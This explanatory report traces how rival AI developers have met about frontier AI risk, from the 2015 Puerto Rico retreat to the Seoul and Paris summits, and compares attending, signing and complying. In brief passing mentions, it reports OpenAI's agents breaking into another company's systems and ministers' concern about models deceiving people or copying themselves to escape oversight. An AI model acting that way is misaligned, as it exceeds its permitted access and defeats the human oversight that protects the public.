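# Meetings on frontier AI risk: who takes part and whether rival developers join

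## What is a convening on frontier AI risk, and who is invited?

A convening on frontier AI risk is a meeting, or a longer process of drafting a text, that brings separate parties together to address the dangers of the most capable AI systems. The convener, which may be a government, a company or a charity, calls it and chooses whom to invite. Since 2015, most guests have been officials, academic researchers, people from the companies that build the systems, and members of civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business such as rights groups, unions, charities and campaigns. Some convenings produce a signed text, while others have no publicly visible result.

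The usual argument for these meetings is that the problem is too large for any one party. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a signed declaration from a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted in November 2026, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. It lists five earlier meetings and texts that it builds on, including a session of the UN Security Council seven weeks before. A handful of companies keep getting invited, and each time they have to decide whether to take part alongside their competitors.

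The term "frontier AI" is meant to cover different models as the technology advances. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, which helped prepare for a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, defines it as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model that met this definition in 2023 falls far short of it now. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* gives a definition that is easier to test. The Forum, a non-profit funded by several AI companies, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. It deliberately made this definition broad enough to include more companies than the current leaders.

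The definition of "frontier" affects who has a claim to be invited. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best freely downloadable models about four months behind the best closed ones in September 2026. The makers of the downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are excluded if "frontier" means only the most capable models, but they probably qualify under the Forum's twelve-month test.

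### The companies

Developers are the companies that train frontier AI. OpenAI, in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Alphabet owns Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models; agreements usually list it as just "Google". Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, builds the Muse models. Microsoft trains its own models and is also a large investor in OpenAI, so it partly owns a competitor. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and some reports call it SpaceXAI. Mistral, in Paris, is the only European developer of the seven. They compete closely. Euronews' *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week* (2026) reports that three of them released new models within days of each other that July.

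They differ in how they release what they build. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Most developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, while the maker of an open-weight model lets anyone download and run it. (This is less than open source in the strict sense. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition requires.)

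Among the seven, Mistral and Meta release the most capable open-weight models. Mistral released the weights of its flagship, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, a few days after unveiling two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it keeps closed (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released the weights of smaller or older models, and Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed. Support for open weights extends to companies that keep their best models closed. OpenAI was among the backers of a July 2026 letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

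Releasing a model's weights limits what a company can promise. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it overnight or add filters, but it can't do this to copies on other people's machines. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release for roughly this reason, since the model has to resist misuse without the guardrails of a hosted service.

### Five formats

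The host country of a government summit chooses the subject and the guests, and the subject strongly influences who is invited. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the Bletchley meeting to frontier AI and a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, so only a small number of companies were obvious candidates for an invitation. Ministers and executives give speeches on the record and also talk in closed sessions, which outsiders usually learn about only from a chair's summary without names. The main product is a diplomatic text. At Bletchley this was the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which was signed by countries but not by the companies that attended.

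A leaders' roundtable is smaller and quicker, and the host decides whom to invite. On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted executives of the major American AI companies at the White House. The same day, he published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Discussion at a roundtable stays private unless someone repeats it, but the guests tend to speak to the press afterwards, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The one-page accord called for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

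Developers can also convene their own meetings. The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, is an industry body funded by its member companies, whose representatives make up its board. The Forum's *Membership* sets entry conditions that are fairly demanding on paper. An applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and have a review process that may delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research, including third-party evaluations, and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years. As of June 2025 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI and Mistral did not belong. Through the board, existing members have a large say over whether a rival can join. The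 Forum works on best practices, safety research and information sharing, and it does not lobby. Outsiders can read its publications but have no record of which company argued for what.

An industry can have more than one such body. In July 2026, Nvidia led more than 30 companies into an Open Secure AI Alliance, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Uko (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* that the three absent companies all sell closed models.

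Participants in a public drafting process largely choose themselves. The European Commission's AI Office used this format in 2024 and 2025 to write a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Close to a thousand participants, from developers to rights groups, joined through an open call. This is the easiest of the formats for civil society to enter. Independent experts chaired the work and did the writing, and participants commented on three successive drafts. The final text does not show whose comments changed which clauses. It is long and detailed, and each developer decides whether to sign it.

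The closed expert retreat is the oldest format in this field. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held one in Puerto Rico in January 2015 for researchers from universities and industry. Organisers of these retreats invite people one by one, usually as individuals and not as delegates of an employer, and keep the press out. The retreats commonly run under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute. Participants may use the information they receive, but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of any other participant. If an engineer admits at dinner that a safeguard failed, a guest from a rival laboratory may act on that and even publish the lesson, but may not reveal which company it came from or who else was at the table. The Rule is stricter than "on the record", which is how Chatham House runs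 most of its own events, but less strict than "off the record".

A retreat under the Chatham House Rule lets employees of competing companies speak frankly without committing their employers to anything. This is also a weakness, because outsiders can't hold a company to what its employees conceded there. The Puerto Rico meeting produced a public open letter on research priorities, but many retreats produce only personal contacts among the participants.

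### Attending, signing, complying

A company can take part at three levels: attending the meeting in person or by video, signing a text, and complying with that text. Each can happen without the others. For example, a developer that already pays for outside audits may comply with an agreement it never signed. A company may also sign an agreement and then do nothing to carry it out.

Macron's meeting of 9 November 2026 shows that taking part in a convening does not always mean signing its commitments. About 50 people took part, including US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Macron wrote that day that he had obtained commitments from everyone, but the United States is not among the signatories, so he either meant something looser than a signature or was exaggerating. Google and Meta did not sign either. The list of signatories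 does not show whether a missing company attended and declined to sign, was invited but stayed away, or was never invited.

Attendee lists are similarly flawed because they reflect the convener's choices as much as the guests' and don't account for rank. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as the company's representative at the White House. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was giving a keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day, but the company still signed the pact. The lists also don't show why an executive attended, which may be to learn what competitors are planning, to be in the photograph, or to argue for a weaker text.

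Signature counts can also mislead, because not every signatory is primarily a frontier AI developer. Ten companies signed the Paris Call, but only four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral) are among the seven developers above. The other six include Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models, and Synthesia, which makes AI video. One of the six Washington signatories, Nvidia, mainly sells chips.

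Complying is the level that reduces risk, and it is the hardest to observe. Observing it requires a text precise enough to show what counts as a breach, and somebody with enough access to notice one. The White House accord partly meets the first condition, because it is possible to establish whether a company has an independent board committee that reviews its controls. It is weak on the second. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Compliance with the Paris Call is hard to judge for a different reason. Stanciuc reports that its company signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, and Mistral signed eleven days after releasing the weights of Mistral Large 4. Mistral can switch off its own service but not copies on other people's computers, so whether it keeps the promise depends on how the wording is interpreted.

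### Why want a rival in the room?

These companies compete hard, but they meet partly because they face the same regulators and the same public, and an accident at one brings suspicion on all of them. A more specific reason is the cost of safeguards.

If a developer holds back a finished model for sixty days so that outsiders can test it, it loses sixty days of sales, and customers who want the best model now will buy from a competitor that did not wait. Lambert observes that in October 2026, after Mistral and the American start-up Reflection had announced the scores of their new open models, Meta released the weights of a stronger one before either had released its own. If the worry is that a frontier model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the competitor's untested model could do that too. A safeguard that only one company adopts therefore loses that company sales and leaves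 most of the shared risk in place. If all of them wait sixty days, none loses ground to the others and the risk falls for everyone. A developer that takes the danger seriously thus has a selfish reason to want its rivals bound by the same rule, and a reason to hesitate to adopt it until they are.

Some safeguards work differently. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", and if customers pay for trust, a company gains from being careful even if its rivals are not. That is plausible for harms a buyer can trace to the product, such as an agent deleting the buyer's files. It is much less plausible for harms to strangers, which are the reason people call these meetings.

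Companies may also join because a voluntary agreement among rivals could help keep a law away. Duball describes the White House accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. She quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Companies that want real restraint and companies that want to prevent legislation will both attend, and both may sign. They will probably disagree about inspections. A company that wants restraint has good reason to want outsiders to inspect its rivals, even if it must be inspected too, while one that wants to avoid a law will prefer an agreement that nobody can verify.

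Some of this cooperation happens without a convener. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, citing Bloomberg). That account does not mention Meta, xAI or Mistral. Private work among three companies can spread a good technique quickly, but it does not solve the sixty-day problem as long as a capable competitor remains outside the group.

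## How did competing developers first come to meet about AI risk?

Researchers from rival laboratories began meeting about AI risk before their employers did. A charity sent the first invitations in 2015. The companies then set up their own body, and by autumn 2023 the US government was calling the meetings and inviting mostly chief executives.

### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute held a retreat in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, and the institute put attendance at about 80. Its funders included Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included the three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, so these organisers came from only two competing companies. The programme lists nobody from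 Facebook (now Meta).

Guests spent Saturday morning on overview talks and Sunday morning on how and when human-level AI might arrive. Early afternoons were free for discussions on the beach. Saturday's late session covered jobs, and Sunday's covered whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. The meeting produced an open letter on research priorities. DeepMind's founders also happened to spend the long weekend discussing the dangers of AI with two future competitors, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, then a Google researcher, who both helped to found OpenAI in December 2015.

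The follow-up meeting took place at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 5 to 8 January 2017. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, counted 150 participants. The schedule and photo captions in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) show a much wider range of competitors than at the earlier meeting. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Sutskever came from OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman from DeepMind. Larry Page and Eric Schmidt came from Google and its parent, and Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, gave a talk. People from Microsoft, IBM, Apple and the Chinese search company Baidu also attended. Of today's seven most important developers, only Anthropic, xAI and Mistral were missing, as they did not yet exist. Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch sat on a policy panel.

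Participants came more as individuals than as delegates. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Altman first as president of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and then as a co-founder of OpenAI. The secrecy rules were looser than at the Puerto Rico meeting. The organisers posted videos and slides if the speaker agreed, and expected to post nearly everything.

The Asilomar meeting produced 23 principles, and the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports on how society should manage AI, looked for overlaps and condensed the opinions into a draft list. They surveyed the guests before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups added principles and reworded others, sometimes leaving several competing versions of the same one. The organisers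 then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported.

A 90% threshold gives no company a veto. If all 150 people answered, 15 could reject a principle and it would still pass, and probably no single developer had that many people there. The threshold also favours wording that people can accept for different reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed that nobody should assume an upper limit on what AI will be able to do. But he said this principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close, and he thought job losses were a more pressing problem.

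The fifth principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) deals with competition: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It does not specify the standards or what a team should do if a rival cuts corners. Thousands of people have since signed the principles as individuals, without committing their employers to them.

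### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that would study and recommend good practice. Many of the same people were behind it. Horvitz, who had helped to plan both retreats, co-chaired it, and Suleyman's *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016) presented it as a way to break down barriers between the companies' AI teams. Terah Lyons, its first executive director, later told VentureBeat that its founders were research leaders who had in some ways grown up together in the field, rather than the companies' communications departments. She said it was still slow to start, because six fierce competitors first had to agree a memorandum of understanding.

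The companies had mixed motives for forming the partnership. In Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, Horvitz said that a company with slightly better algorithms attracts far more attention, which pushes the whole industry to work faster, and that research on the social effects had fallen behind. In *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, Parloff (2016) thought the aim was at least partly to calm public fears. Both may well be right, since the companies shared an interest in being trusted.

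The Partnership on AI's founders planned a board of ten, with one seat for each company and the rest for academics and non-profits. Apple, the obvious absentee, joined on 27 January 2017 (Vanian, 2017, *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*), and the board grew to six company directors and six others. The bylaws still require equal numbers of each, according to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*, and Google and DeepMind take turns in a single seat.

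The balance was a little less even than it appears, because one of the seats meant to offset the companies went to someone from a competitor. Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI* lists Dario Amodei, then of OpenAI, among the six independent directors. OpenAI was legally a non-profit, so the Partnership on AI counted it alongside the American Civil Liberties Union when announcing 22 new members later in 2017.

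Several rules limited what a company could do with its seat. Directors approve the overall research programme but do not decide what a project concludes. Lyons (2018), in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, told Congress that members chose their working groups and that each group had one chair from a company and one from a non-profit. She told VentureBeat that companies could not veto work on the grounds that it made them look bad. In April 2019, the Partnership warned that AI tools for predicting which defendants would reoffend were not ready to replace cash bail, and called for their use to be suspended. This shows some independence, although bail software was fairly far from the founders' main businesses.

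The Partnership had much less power over what its members did. They agreed to "endeavor to uphold" the eight tenets in the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, which include protecting privacy, keeping AI systems reliable and within secure constraints, and opposing uses that would violate human rights. None of the tenets requires a company to test a model before release, open its systems to inspectors or delay a product. The Partnership relied on its members' sense of ownership, and Lyons hoped that companies would feel compelled to follow standards they had helped to write. It also depended on dues from company members, and any member could leave. Baidu, the only Chinese member, left in 2020, citing its finances, according to Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020). The digital rights group Access Now resigned because it had not seen the Partnership change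 the companies' attitudes.

The first working groups covered jobs, fairness, and the use of AI in settings such as hospitals and transport, where a mistake can kill. Catastrophic risk was not high on the agenda. This probably made it easier for competitors to join, since they could accept the agenda without agreeing on whether AI might one day escape human control.

### The extinction statement

That disagreement became public in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had greatly intensified competition between developers. In March, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Musk, but few came from the leading laboratories. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

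On 30 May, another charity, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three competing laboratories signed it: Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic, which he had co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed.

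There was no meeting. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the Center first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and that it then spread to the laboratories. More than 350 people had signed by publication. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said he had kept the statement to 22 words so that people who disagreed about the exact dangers and remedies could sign it. He called it a "coming-out" for leaders who had voiced such worries only in private.

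The May sentence was also easier to sign because it committed them to nothing, whereas the March letter would have stopped their most important work for half a year. The sentence was short enough for signatories to read it in different ways. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, but wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not expect AI to cause human extinction. He had understood the sentence to mean that AI was a serious risk of roughly the same kind as pandemics and nuclear war.

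The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that "leaders from Meta have not signed". LeCun thought the warnings were overblown, and the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* quotes him as writing that most AI researchers responded to such prophecies by "face palming". He was willing to meet people who disagreed with him, and had spoken at Asilomar and represented Facebook on the Partnership's board. One Asilomar principle even mentioned existential risks, but it asked only for efforts in proportion to their expected impact, so someone who thought that impact was near zero could accept it. The 2023 statement put AI on a level with nuclear war, and LeCun could not sign it without giving up his position. His opinion does not fully explain Meta's absence, though, because he did not run the company and none of its other leaders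 signed either.

Although Musk had backed the pause, Fortune (2023) noted that he did not sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in May. The statement's undated list of signatories includes two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. Musk did not announce that company until July, so they either signed later or updated their job titles.

### The White House and the Senate

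Governments could offer companies more than a charity could, and could also threaten them with more. Altman and Amodei were among the executives who met President Biden and Vice President Harris in early May 2023. Meta was not invited to that meeting, but it was included on 21 July, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least three of their representatives had been at Asilomar: Amodei; Kent Walker, Google's senior lawyer; and Suleyman, who had left Google to found Inflection.

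The text contained eight promises. The companies would have people inside and outside the firm attack their models before release to look for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect the weights of unreleased models, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. They would also study AI's risks to society and build AI that helps with society's biggest problems. Most of the promises covered only future models more powerful than those already on the market, and they were to last until similar rules became law. The text included no penalties and named nobody to check whether the companies complied.

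Meta could sign these promises without conceding anything about extinction, which they did not mention. The promise to guard model weights covered only unreleased ones, so it did not conflict with Meta's release of its Llama 2 weights three days earlier.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. xAI and Mistral were not in any of these groups. Both were months old in 2023, and neither had released a model by September, so their absence that year is weak evidence that they were reluctant to join.

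Musk did come to the Senate the next day, 13 September, when Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, and three other senators from both parties held the first of nine "AI Insight Forums". Musk was in one room with Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and their critics. The critics included Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, Meredith Stiehm of the screenwriters' union, and Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Mistral did not attend. Reporters had to stay outside, and senators could listen but not question the guests aloud.

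The forum required less of the companies than the White House had, since nobody had to sign anything. That may be why it drew both Musk and Zuckerberg only weeks after they had publicly discussed fighting each other in a cage. Schumer said afterwards that he had asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and that every guest had raised a hand. The question left open what the rules should be and who should have to follow them. In May 2024, he and his three colleagues published a policy roadmap that recommended areas for legislation but was not itself a bill.

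## Who came to the government AI summits, and what did companies sign there?

Seven weeks after Schumer's forum on American law, the British government brought many of the same companies together at Bletchley Park with officials from 27 other countries, including China. This was the first in a series of international summits, followed by Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The developers made their strongest joint promise on safety at Seoul, the smallest of the four.

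### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted the 2023 AI Safety Summit to be small and narrowly focused. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists five objectives. Four concerned the risks of AI: a shared understanding of them, a process for countries to work together on them, measures that individual organisations should take, and joint research on testing models. The fifth was to showcase the good that AI could do. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the summit, said a month beforehand that only about 100 people would attend, and he planned to divide the places among ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society.

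About 150 people attended the UK summit. The government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 27 visiting governments, seven international bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 industry organisations. Half of the industry organisations were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Mistral were all on the list. This was new because Mistral had not joined the White House commitments or attended Schumer's forum. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent also attended.

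On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. In the text published by the UK government, they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but did not oblige them to do anything. New Zealand attended but did not join the declaration until October 2024.

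On the second day, the leaders or deputies of ten countries and the EU met in a smaller group with the developers and three people from civil society. China's government was not part of this group. The meeting produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The statement names all seven developers, along with Amazon Web Services and Inflection.

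Britain issued the document as a chair's statement, so the companies did not quite sign it. Most of its specific plans are for governments, which would build their own testing capacity and work towards shared methods. The chair's summary is a little firmer about the companies, recording that they agreed to support independent testing of the next version of their models. Neither document gives a date, describes what access the testers would get, or sets out what would happen if a company refused. By late April 2024, three of four developers that had agreed to open their systems before release had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

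On 27 October, five days before the Bletchley summit opened, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published accounts of their safety policies, but xAI and Mistral did not. Participants at the summit pressed every frontier developer to publish such policies and develop them further, and six months later that demand became the core of the Seoul text.

The guests also discussed tougher measures but left them for later. Several wanted to turn voluntary promises into law. Some suggested that governments should presume a powerful model dangerous until its developer showed it was safe, or that officials should begin testing models during training. The guests also debated open-source models, which some saw as a particular safety risk and others as a source of innovation and transparency.

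### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Korean hosts wanted it to cover innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. National leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met in person on the second. The organisers billed it as a "mini summit", and attendance was lower than at Bletchley, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The UK government's participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes 20 governments, 18 organisations from industry and only nine from academia and civil society. All seven developers came again.

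The governments at the Seoul summit produced three texts, which appear together in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent on cooperation between their safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. China sent officials to the ministers' meeting but signed none of the three texts.

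The ministers were worried about models that could help people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons, and about models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

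### What the companies signed in Seoul

Sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China.

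Tencent, LG AI Research and SK Telecom were on the participants list but did not sign, while Zhipu and Inflection signed without being on the list.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would manage severe risks from its frontier models. The companies had until the summit in France, a little under nine months later, to do so. The policy database AGORA reproduces the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It contains eight numbered commitments, most of which concern the framework's contents or the company's duty to follow it.

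The central requirement is that a company set a threshold at which a severe risk from a model would be "intolerable" unless the company had adequately reduced it. The company can define the threshold by the model's capabilities, by an estimate of the risk, or by the safeguards and setting in which people will use the model. For example, a developer might set the threshold at a model that gives a person with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. The company must explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of situations that would cross it. It must also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

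The company then has to assess its models against the threshold, including before release and, "as appropriate", during training. It must monitor how close each model is to the threshold, describe the safeguards that will keep the risk below it, and state in advance what it will do if a model reaches it. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

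The remaining commitments deal with accountability. Companies must assign named roles and enough resources to the work, and tell the public how they are carrying it out. They may withhold details that would increase the risk or do commercial harm disproportionate to the benefit to society, but should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They must also explain "how, if at all", outsiders take part in checking their models and their adherence to the framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

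The Seoul commitments went much further than the White House commitments that earlier signatories had made, which did not include a promise to stop. The Seoul text also restates all eight White House promises in a paragraph on best practice, so xAI and Mistral, which had not made them in 2023, accepted them too.

The weakness is that each company decides almost everything for itself. It sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them and whether its safeguards are adequate. It may also change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. Two rivals can therefore both comply while setting very different thresholds, and a cautious developer that holds back a model has no assurance that a competitor will hold back a similar one. It does get a public document from each rival, which anyone can compare with its own. Ben Garfinkel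 of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected this to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

That freedom is probably the main reason all seven developers signed. Some of them were already doing much of what the text required. Anna Makanju of OpenAI compared it to the Preparedness Framework that her company had adopted the year before. The text also allowed developers to release model weights, since, like the White House commitments, it protects only unreleased ones. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, used his statement of support to promote Llama 3, which Meta had just released openly. In principle, the promise to stop binds an open-weight developer more tightly than others, because the developer can't recall a model that turns out to exceed the risk limit, but such a developer also sets that limit itself.

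The signatories hoped for different next steps. Dan Hendrycks, who had organised the extinction statement and was now advising xAI on safety, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Clegg asked for international initiatives to be streamlined.

More organisations joined the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). At least twelve developers have published safety frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades them.

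A second company text from Seoul, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, is easy to confuse with the first. Fourteen companies, including Google, IBM, Samsung and Naver, signed it on 22 May. They promised to "minimize risks" and continue research on responsible AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leading AI firms pledge responsible tech development* (2024). The opening of the pledge, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), is mostly about building up the AI industry, creating value and supporting social progress.

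### Paris, February 2025

Emmanuel Macron called the third summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and wanted it to attract investment, though he would host a meeting on AI safety in November 2026. India co-chaired the summit. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* gives the official aim as establishing scientific foundations, solutions and standards for more sustainable AI that works in the public interest. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* puts attendance at more than 1,000 people from more than 100 countries, with around 100 side events, and reports that France announced over €109 billion in investment commitments.

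A working group on AI governance met for seven months to prepare for the summit. Its members included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, according to its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

*4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies at the Grand Palais. Sundar Pichai of Google and Arthur Mensch of Mistral gave speeches in favour of moving faster. "The biggest risk could be missing out," Pichai said, according to Axios (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025).

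The Paris summit was the obvious occasion for companies to present their safety frameworks, because the Seoul deadline had arrived. CSIS found that many companies had published a framework but none presented it at the summit. They talked about innovation and showed new products instead. The joint initiative they did join in Paris was a coalition for sustainable AI, which The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) describes as uniting leading companies in the sector. The coalition dealt with the environment and did not address thresholds for dangerous models.

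Around 60 countries, including China, signed the governments' declaration, along with the EU and the African Union. They supported wider access to AI, attention to its energy use, and a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. CSIS noted that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. Researchers still discussed loss of human control at the side events, where Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, presented the first full edition of the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

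### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a government minister, gave the same explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. However, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC it was hard to identify anything in the text that the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

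The government complained mostly about what the text left out, which is consistent with its decision days after the summit to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His puzzlement would be fair if the government had objected to something in the text.

The Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no official reason. CSIS reported that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He also warned against excessive regulation.

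The stated and reported reasons suggest that Britain was not simply following the United States when it declined to sign the declaration. Britain wanted more detail on global governance, while the United States seems to have thought there was already too much of it. France could hardly have redrafted the declaration to satisfy both.

### New Delhi, February 2026

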